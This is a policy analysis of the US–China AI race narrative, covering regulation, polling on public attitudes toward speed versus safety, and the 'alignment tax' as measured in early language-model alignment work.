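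American policy now allows some chip sales to China while limiting its access to advanced chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Chinese buyers can get Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence. But on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

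### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In its pure form, the belief is that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any risk reduction from oversight could, so governments should win first and regulate later. Few people put it so starkly. In May 2025 Altman told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", a weaker position that could still rule out much regulation in practice.

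The record of rules that governments dropped is mixed. The table covers the main cases.

| Rule | Outcome | Race argument | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | The White House said its "onerous" requirements threatened American leadership | The 2024 Republican platform had already promised repeal, partly on ideological grounds |
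| California's SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it | Opponents said China would take the lead | Newsom's objection to the bill's focus on model size; industry lobbying |
| State AI laws in general | The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, but it did not become law | Supporters said America would otherwise lose to China | Companies' dislike of many different state rules |
| China's draft licensing of generative AI | The final rules of July 2023 dropped blanket licensing | Scholars infer a wish to help Chinese firms compete | Economic growth; a draft rule on accuracy that firms couldn't meet |

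Only the first row concerns an American rule already in force, and Trump revoked it on the day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks later said R1 proved Trump right, but the release can't have prompted the revocation. Abiri's account is therefore more convincing about rules that governments never adopted than about rules they dismantled. The companies' resistance to regulation also doesn't depend on China. In 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if its rules proved too strict.

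Abiri's more useful contribution is to ask whether the sacrifice would work. He argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions all hold.

1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow companies down enough to matter.
3. Getting there first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

He cites Stanford's AI Index against the first. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the gap on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. The narrowing gaps are good evidence that followers catch up on existing tests, though the MMLU gap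 shrank partly because the best models had little room left to improve. They are weaker evidence about a lead in AI research itself, where a head start might compound.

Abiri's evidence against the second assumption is weaker. He cites Britain's financial "sandbox", in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision. It cut authorisation time by 40%, and firms that completed testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the firms that finish such a programme are probably stronger to begin with. He also cites the fall in the median review time for new American drugs, from 26.6 months to about 9.9, after Congress reformed the process. This shows that regulators can work faster, but also that they were slow before the reform.

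Abiri's Chinese examples are mixed. Most leading Chinese models passed the official filing process within weeks, but Baidu's chatbot ERNIE waited about six months for its security assessment. That delay would matter a lot in a field where, by his own account, leads last only months. His more modest claim, that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one, still holds. The examples also undermine the industry's portrayal of Chinese firms as racing ahead without constraint.

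On the third assumption, Abiri argues that unregulated racing spreads tools for cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, helps more people make biological weapons in the medium term, and leaves countries with systems they can't control in the long term. His evidence on diffusion also counts against relying on national rules, because if a rival reproduces a dangerous capability within months, American regulation alone may only delay the danger. Unilateral rules still protect against accidents at home, but the wider benefits depend on other countries adopting similar ones, and Abiri blames the race frame for making governments wary of binding limits. He notes that governments including the United States and China recognised the risks of advanced AI in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, but made only one binding commitment, to meet again.

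### Better us than them

Laboratories that worry about catastrophe have their own version of the race frame. They argue that someone will build very powerful AI anyway, so it is better for careful developers in democracies to lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, but that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

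The 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, described an "entente strategy" that he credited to a RAND draft. A coalition of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to key chips. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI. By May 2026 Anthropic had also published "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership", which the blog post *Science Fiction Double Feature* (2026) discusses alongside a manifesto from Palantir.

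Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, also from 2024, was more urgent. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund, now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. These investments give him a financial interest in governments agreeing with him, although someone who believed the essay would naturally invest the same way.

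It is reasonable to care who builds a system that could escape control or give its owner enormous power, and how careful they are. But the conclusion that careful people should race depends on several further claims. *counter considerations on ai arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates them. Even if a project to build AI with a decisive advantage looks like a good bet in isolation, one must also show that it remains America's best option after rivals and allies react. During the space race, for example, the two superpowers repeatedly tried to outdo each other. The entente strategy seems especially likely to provoke a reaction, because China's leaders would have to give up their political system or face a stronger enemy.

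A second problem is that almost every laboratory can think of itself as the careful one. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, which added another strong competitor to the field. Founding it may have been worthwhile if its example made other laboratories safer, but in Armstrong and colleagues' game-theoretic model, an extra team raises the danger when competition is already tight. Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that the actual race to AGI is mainly among American companies. If so, a company that slowed down would usually lose the lead to another American company, so fear of China is a poor reason not to ask them all to slow down together.

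### Is China racing to general AI?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his reasoning at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but that the story differs in important respects from the way people in China talk about AI, and that many of its Western promoters would profit from the policies they recommend. He calls the fiction dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling. He disputes the idea of a race for decisive advantage, so evidence that Chinese companies compete hard doesn't refute him.

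The policy documents mostly support him. China's AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government says only that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably need. The Chinese phrase for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a single breakthrough.

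Official documents are limited evidence, because a government with a secret AGI programme would be unlikely to announce it. Spending is harder to hide. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But low spending may partly reflect American export controls rather than a lack of ambition, because the controls make computing power scarce in China, which limits what a laboratory there can usefully spend. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through industry suits a country with fewer advanced chips and plenty of factories and industrial data.

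Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips while China builds up its own chip industry, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This is limited evidence against an all-out sprint, since a government in one would presumably want every chip it could buy. Ordering few makes more sense for a country that puts self-reliance ahead of speed, though it might still want to win a longer contest.

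In China, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that China must "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. Gao Wen, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, has described AI in the People's Daily as the commanding height of great-power competition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites the Bank of China's announcement of one trillion yuan in investment and reports that the authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

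Taken together, this is good evidence that China wants to lead the AI industry and avoid depending on American suppliers, but not that it is running a state-led sprint to AGI. Rendall and colleagues reach much the same conclusion but qualify it with "yet". China could change course quickly if its leaders came to believe that AGI was close or that the United States was about to get it.

American talk of an AI race may already be affecting the debate in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, and it concerns a debate rather than a decision, but it shows a specific way the race frame could do harm.

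Kerry McInerney, in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), argues that the frame also has racial content. She connects talk of a US–China AI arms race with the idea of a clash of civilisations and with the old "yellow peril", in which Western writers imagined Asian people as a collective threat. She interprets rhetoric and doesn't measure how many listeners pick up the implication. Her argument applies more to suspicion of researchers because they are Chinese than to criticism of China's government, such as a senator's objection that Chinese AI must reinforce the Communist Party's values. Such suspicion would also hurt America's chances of winning the race, since 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds, according to a count that Abiri cites.

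### In defence of the frame

The race frame can be well defended even if China isn't rushing to build AGI. Chinese companies are close behind American ones, the two militaries are rivals, and outsiders can't see what the Chinese government decides in private. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a government that waited for proof of a Chinese AGI programme might get it too late to respond. It could then face an authoritarian state with much stronger cyber and military capabilities.

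The race frame has also helped some people who worry about AI risk. Nvidia had a strong reason to fight chip controls, which it expected to cut its sales by $8 billion in a single quarter of 2025. Rivalry with China gave the controls a national-security justification that fear of runaway AI probably could not have provided in 2022. The frame was useful if the goal is to limit how many governments and companies can train the most powerful systems, though Abiri argues that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods.

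However, preparing for a race, unlike insuring against a fire, can make the event more likely, and nobody knows with any confidence how the Chinese government interprets American conduct. The defence therefore justifies watching China closely and keeping some lead, but it gives much less support to the Action Plan's goal of global dominance and hardly any to dropping safety rules that cause little delay.

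### The talks of autumn 2026

Since September 2026 the United States and China have been negotiating about AI risks while continuing to compete. At a Washington summit that ended on 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including today's systems. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but kept using the term artificial intelligence (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

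Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. An AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country is one likely reason for a notification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

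On 10 November Bessent described a broader agenda, in which he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new chip restrictions came six days later, and Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account is less specific. The state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

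Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and he may be right that rivals can accept a limit like this one. Neither side gives up much, since neither is likely to want a machine starting a war on its own. Checking compliance is harder. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep their existing promises about human control of nuclear weapons, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch.

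Limits on AI development itself look much further off. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that some aspects of the technology needed careful handling but rejected any "globalist" regulation that might restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over AI chips also remain open. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

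## How the public responds to race messages

Polls show that most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but when pollsters make them choose between leading and being careful, more choose being careful. Yet politicians and companies that invoke the race with China often speak as if voters want to win it. The most direct experiment on whether race language changes what people want dates from 2018.

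### Zhang and Dafoe's experiment

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling company YouGov carried out in June 2018. Two philanthropic funders, the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Good Ventures, paid for the research.

Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. Chance then divided them into four groups of about 500. The control group read nothing more, and each of the others read a short article:

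- In the nationalist article, some military and industry leaders wanted the government to spend much more to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- In the war-risk article, prominent thinkers feared that both countries would rush out military systems they could not fully understand or control. Elon Musk called competition over AI the likeliest cause of a third world war.
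- The common-humanity article contained the same warning word for word, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but could also serve the good of the world.

Participants then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The percentages below come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, and the mean scores are calculated from them.

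| Group | Agree with military investment | Disagree with it | Mean score for it | Agree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 51% |

Only the war-risk article had a clear effect. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, Zhang and Dafoe wrote that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. A reader could easily take this to mean 27 percentage points, but the share who agreed fell by only three points. The 27% appears to be the relative fall in the mean score, from 0.61 to 0.45. (The numbers match if "don't know" answers count as the overall average, which is the rule in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*.)

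A percentage change in such a score means very little because the zero point is arbitrary. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the mean would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of less than 5%. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary* describes the result better, as a slight decrease in support.

Even the slight decrease may be partly due to chance. The experiment tested three articles against two statements, and only one of the six comparisons showed a clear effect. The common-humanity article described the same dangers in the same words but did not change support for military investment. Musk's mention of a world war may explain the difference, or Hawking's more hopeful ending may have softened the warning, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

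The nationalist article did not raise support for military investment at all. This is some evidence against the view that race rhetoric easily stirs up the public, but the design limits what we can conclude. Every participant, including the control group, had already read that an arms race was beginning, and both statements mentioned it again, so the experiment tested the effect of adding messages to the race frame, not the effect of the frame itself. It could also have missed an effect as large as that of the crime metaphors, because groups of 500 are too small to reliably detect differences under about nine percentage points in a yes-or-no answer.

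People's support for more military investment in AI was almost unrelated to their support for cooperating with China. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that people treated them as strict opposites. Among readers of the war-risk article, the correlation was still weak at −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

A more recent survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), covered 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. It found that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of military AI. The researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps people who consider a technology dangerous want their own side to have it. The finding is a correlation, though, and it doesn't contradict the small effect of the war-risk article.

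### How much Americans want to lead

In spring 2025 the research institute RAND asked 2,000 adults how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI development and use. On a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or more. The answers were nearly identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) overstates these results in calling them "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a contest America must win, because respondents could call leadership important without giving anything up.

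In RAND's analysis, people who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND adjusted for sex, age and education, but they were hardly more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that people support American leadership largely because of the technology's opportunities, while worry about Chinese leadership reflects broader attitudes to China. If so, a speech about beating China and a speech about curing diseases could both win support for the same research budget, though from somewhat different people.

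Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a lower figure. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, and 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and the total of 77% is close to the share who chose 6 or more in RAND's survey, so the two polls don't show that enthusiasm fell.

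Pew also asked which country was more advanced. Only 12% said the United States, while 36% said China, 18% said they were about equal and 33% were not sure. One might expect people who think their country is behind to be the keenest to catch up, but the group differences run the other way:

| Group | China is more advanced | US leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and leaners | 30% | 54% |
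| Democrats and leaners | 43% | 34% |
| Men | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |

These figures give some reason to doubt that telling Americans they are losing would be enough to make them want to speed up. However, within each group, the people who think China is ahead could still be the ones who want to race.

Many Americans already seem to expect to lose the AI race. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, found that 15% of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) contrasts this with 1965, when nearly half thought the country was ahead of Russia in space. The comparison is loose, since the 1965 question was about the present and the AI question was about the next decade.

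Competition with China comes near the bottom of the public's priorities when a survey lists several goals together. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. Just under half called competing with China extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

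The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, commissioned a poll that also found AI guardrails and copyright protection to be more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The AP-NORC poll is much better evidence for this ranking, because many of the coalition's members fear that AI will take their work, and Jones's March report for Semafor gives neither the sample size nor the questions.

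### When pollsters force a choice

Ranking goals is different from trading one for another. In 2024, TIME reported on a poll about the trade-off commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a poll that one Democratic and one Republican firm ran for the network. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, Swartz (2026) describes a poll by his own polling company, Change Research.

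TheBlaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the results of a September 2026 poll about slowing down AI, which the London firm Public First ran for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a survey the university ran with its schools of computing and business. In the table, quotation marks show original wording and the rest is paraphrase.

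| Poll | Date and sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June 2024, 1,040 Americans | A "careful controlled approach", or going "as fast as possible" to get extremely powerful AI first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
| Fox News | December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
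| Change Research | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico | September 2026, 2,064 adults | Slow down to reduce the risk to humanity and perhaps fall behind, or carry on | 48% slow down, 31% carry on, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026, adults nationwide | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

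Caution was the more popular choice in all five polls, but the margin depended heavily on the options offered. The AI Policy Institute's careful approach included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development but not the possibility of losing the lead. Change Research mentioned China, but its public summary gives neither the percentages nor the full question, so we can't tell how large the majority was.

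The Politico poll is the best evidence against the claim that the public clearly puts safety first. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's conclusion that Americans are "split" on whether slowing down is acceptable if it could mean falling behind, even though 63% see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% for slowing down and 40% for carrying on.

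Part of the difference from the Fox result comes from people who had no opinion. Among respondents to Politico's poll who gave one, about 61% preferred to slow down. Slowing the whole field is also a bigger demand than making companies meet a standard, so some people could reasonably support the standard and oppose the slowdown.

### Why both answers can be sincere

In a Quinnipiac poll, 81% of respondents said safety should come before staying ahead in the innovation race, and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, according to El Balad's Arabic news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. These figures add up to 150%, so at least half of the sample must have said both. In March 2025, Change Research also found that majorities of the 2,299 voters it surveyed wanted to keep America's lead and wanted stricter rules, even at some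 cost to American companies.

A rating measures how much someone values a goal, while a forced choice shows only which of two goals they value more. Suppose every voter rates leadership at 8 out of 10 and safety at 9. They will all say leadership is important if a pollster asks about it alone, but they will all pick safety if they have to choose. Both results are accurate, but a politician who sees only the first could conclude that voters want to race regardless of the risks, and a campaigner who sees only the second could conclude that they don't mind losing.

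Some people probably also reject the trade-off. A voter who thinks, as Abiri does, that well-designed rules would barely slow American companies would expect to lose little by choosing the rules. Others may want to lead by building AI that works reliably, and see safety standards as part of that.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but the most common preference was to slow development down. These views are consistent if the United States has a comfortable lead, or if China slows down too. But since so few people in Pew's survey thought the United States was ahead, many of CBS's respondents may not have weighed one answer against the other.

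### The missing experiment

All these polls measure opinions that people already held after years of hearing about a race. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare race wording with neutral wording about AI.

The closest recent work is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants compared possible designs for AI regulation whose features varied at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. Across the seven countries combined, people preferred international to national regulation. In every country, they preferred safety to innovation as the objective. The Chinese public's preference for safety is useful to know about because race talk tends to present China as a country that would never hold back. But people who prefer safety to innovation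 in general may not prefer it to victory over a named rival.

A direct test of the race frame would be fairly cheap. One group would read that the United States and China are "racing to develop" AI, a second that both countries "are developing" it, and a third would read nothing about China. All three would answer the same question about safety rules. Detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,600 people per group, roughly three times as many as Zhang and Dafoe had. Identical answers wouldn't rule out an influence, because one more sentence about a race may add little for people who have been hearing about it since 2017.

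## The alignment tax: what it measures

If AI companies are racing, it matters how much safety work slows them down. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra money, delay or lost performance that comes with building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's entry on the term describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system works just as well, so nobody has a reason to release an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between, but its size depends heavily on whether one measures money, delay or performance.

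### Where the term came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that an aligned system takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing, and because its developers can't always use the fastest method. He compared a responsible project, which hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%, with one that cuts every corner. Given the same ideas and computers, he expected the responsible project to need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever was less. If the reckless project took three years, the responsible one would need at least four and a half.

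Yudkowsky relied on analogies, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that was almost free of bugs but cost 100 times as much per line. These cases show that reliability is expensive, but they are little help in judging whether 50% is the right figure for AI.

He wrote about added time rather than a tax. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits him with the idea and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularising the term. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates Christiano's talk on the subject to 2020, but his own note, *AI alignment landscape*, dates it to 2019. According to the forum's summary, he distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. The first is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The second is to reduce it, by developing algorithms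 that are easier to align. A government can help with the first by passing a law, but the second is mostly a job for researchers.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead credits Askell, Bai and colleagues with the first study of the tax, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). That may be right if "study" means measuring the tax in language models, but the idea is at least four years older.

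### Leike's three taxes

By January 2023 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, had divided the cost into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- The performance tax is the capability a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned version.
- The development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate its answers.
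- The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, and having a sufficiently aligned one.

If the unaligned model scores *Z* on some test and the aligned model scores *Z*′, the share of performance lost is (*Z* − *Z*′)/*Z*. A fall from 80% to 78% is therefore a tax of 2.5%. It is also a loss of two percentage points, and a 10% rise in errors, from 20 to 22 in every hundred. Since all three descriptions are correct, a percentage on its own isn't very informative.

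Leike prefers to measure how much extra computing the aligned model needs during use to get back to the original score. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. An advantage of this measure is that it converts lost performance into money. But it only works if extra attempts produce better answers and something can reliably pick the best one. Leike's second example seems to contain a slip. He puts the tax at 40% if a tenth of all tasks require the best of four answers, but each of those tasks needs only three extra answers, so by his own definition it should be 30%.

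Leike made a "pretty rough" guess at the development tax. Aligning InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used model trained to follow instructions, cost perhaps 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. Most of that cost doesn't depend on model size. The time tax was about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could reuse enough data and code to do the same work in about three. He did not expect such savings to continue indefinitely, because people will struggle to judge the work of more capable models and will need new methods to train them.

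Which tax matters most depends on what the model is for. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive when companies sell similar models and customers can switch easily. He mentioned OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he acknowledged that the products differed in other ways.

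A model that does alignment research inside a laboratory doesn't have to compete for customers, so the laboratory could tolerate a higher alignment tax on it. If this research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model when done with an untaxed system, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a laboratory could probably afford. Delay would still matter, because alignment research might fall behind the systems it is supposed to make safe.

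A method can also have a low tax on two of these measures and a high tax on the third. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* uses a similar division into performance, cost and date. It rates training advanced AI to have human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not competitive on date, because the training would probably be hard to get right.

### A worked example

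Suppose a leading laboratory could build an unaligned model in 100 weeks for $1 billion, and the model would score 80 on an important test. Aligning it lowers the score to 78, adds $10 million to the cost and delays release by three weeks. The performance tax is 2.5%, the development tax is 1% and the delay is 3% of the project's length, so none of them looks alarming.

Now suppose a rival is twelve weeks behind and skips the alignment work. The three-week delay uses up a quarter of the laboratory's lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, the delay could easily matter more than the other two taxes. The performance tax would matter more if the rival's model were going to score 79.

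With Yudkowsky's 50%, the delay would be 50 weeks, more than four times the laboratory's twelve-week lead. If the rival had to do the same work, the laboratory would keep its lead. A rule that applies to everyone can therefore make the tax much easier to accept.

The laboratory could also exchange a tax on its time for a tax on its money, for example by hiring more people to rate answers so that the work finishes a week earlier. That money is then unavailable for improving performance. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* uses a model developed by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author, in which competitors divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete.

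### A tax that changes with capability

Stating the tax as a single percentage also implies that it stays the same as AI improves. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) proposes treating it as a function of capability instead. Let *C* be the total investment in making a technology more capable, and *S* the total safety investment needed at that level of capability. The tax is then *S*/*C*, which can rise or fall as *C* grows.

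Some problems are "once-and-done". For example, after engineers learned to build with fire-resistant materials, they could use the same solution in much larger buildings. Others, like computer security, are ongoing because each new system gives attackers new openings. Many are a mixture, with a large initial research cost followed by a small permanent one. The invented figures below show how costs change over time in each case.

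| Total investment in capability | Once-and-done: $500 million in all | Ongoing: 10% of capability investment | Mixed: $500 million plus 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| $10 billion | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| $100 billion | 0.5% | 10% | 1.5% |

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, since a powerless technology needs few safeguards, then peak and settle at some long-run level. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether people can coordinate to pay. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay, while one that reaches 1,000 times the spending on capability would need very serious coordination. He then considers how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and how high the long-run level is.

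Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax for AI will probably peak when systems are mildly or moderately superintelligent. If so, a low tax on current models is weak evidence about the hardest period. His tax also measures what safety requires, whereas Leike's three taxes measure what a developer actually gives up. A company that does hardly any alignment work has a very low tax in Leike's sense, but its system may still be dangerous.

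He acknowledges that safety is a matter of degree, so each level of acceptable risk has its own curve. For AI these curves may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Some safety work may also be impossible to start until systems reach a certain level, in which case spending more beforehand wouldn't remove the delay.

### The early measurements

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested a very light form of alignment. Before each task, they gave the model a prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They compared models with and without the prompt, in sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

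On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse but made the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a language test, it reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't depend much on model size. Changes in the test's formatting had a much larger effect than the prompt. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger forms of alignment might still reduce performance. A prompt is about the weakest form, since it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

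OpenAI made InstructGPT by changing GPT-3's parameters, using a method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's own attempts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers to which the second model gave high scores. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests.

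To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in some of the original training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. The table shows the percentage of GPT-3's score that the largest model lost with and without this mixing, calculated from the published scores. Some tests gave the model a few solved examples first.

| Test | No mixing, no examples | Mixing, no examples | No mixing, with examples | Mixing, with examples |
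|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 32% | 7% | 26% | No loss |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 52% | 45% | 21% | 5% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 5% | Gain of 3% | 4% | Gain of 4% |
| French-to-English translation | 38% | 12% | 33% | 8% |

Mixing removed most of the losses, but on DROP without examples the model still lost nearly half of GPT-3's score. Ouyang and colleagues call their method "low-tax", which fits most of the results but not this one. They also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, but even 100 times the usual penalty didn't eliminate the losses.

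The fix, mixing, doubled the length of this stage of training, but the final training runs still used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Leike's guess of 5 to 20% is higher because it also covers people's work. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, so for the task OpenAI cared about, the tax was arguably negative.

### Reasoning models

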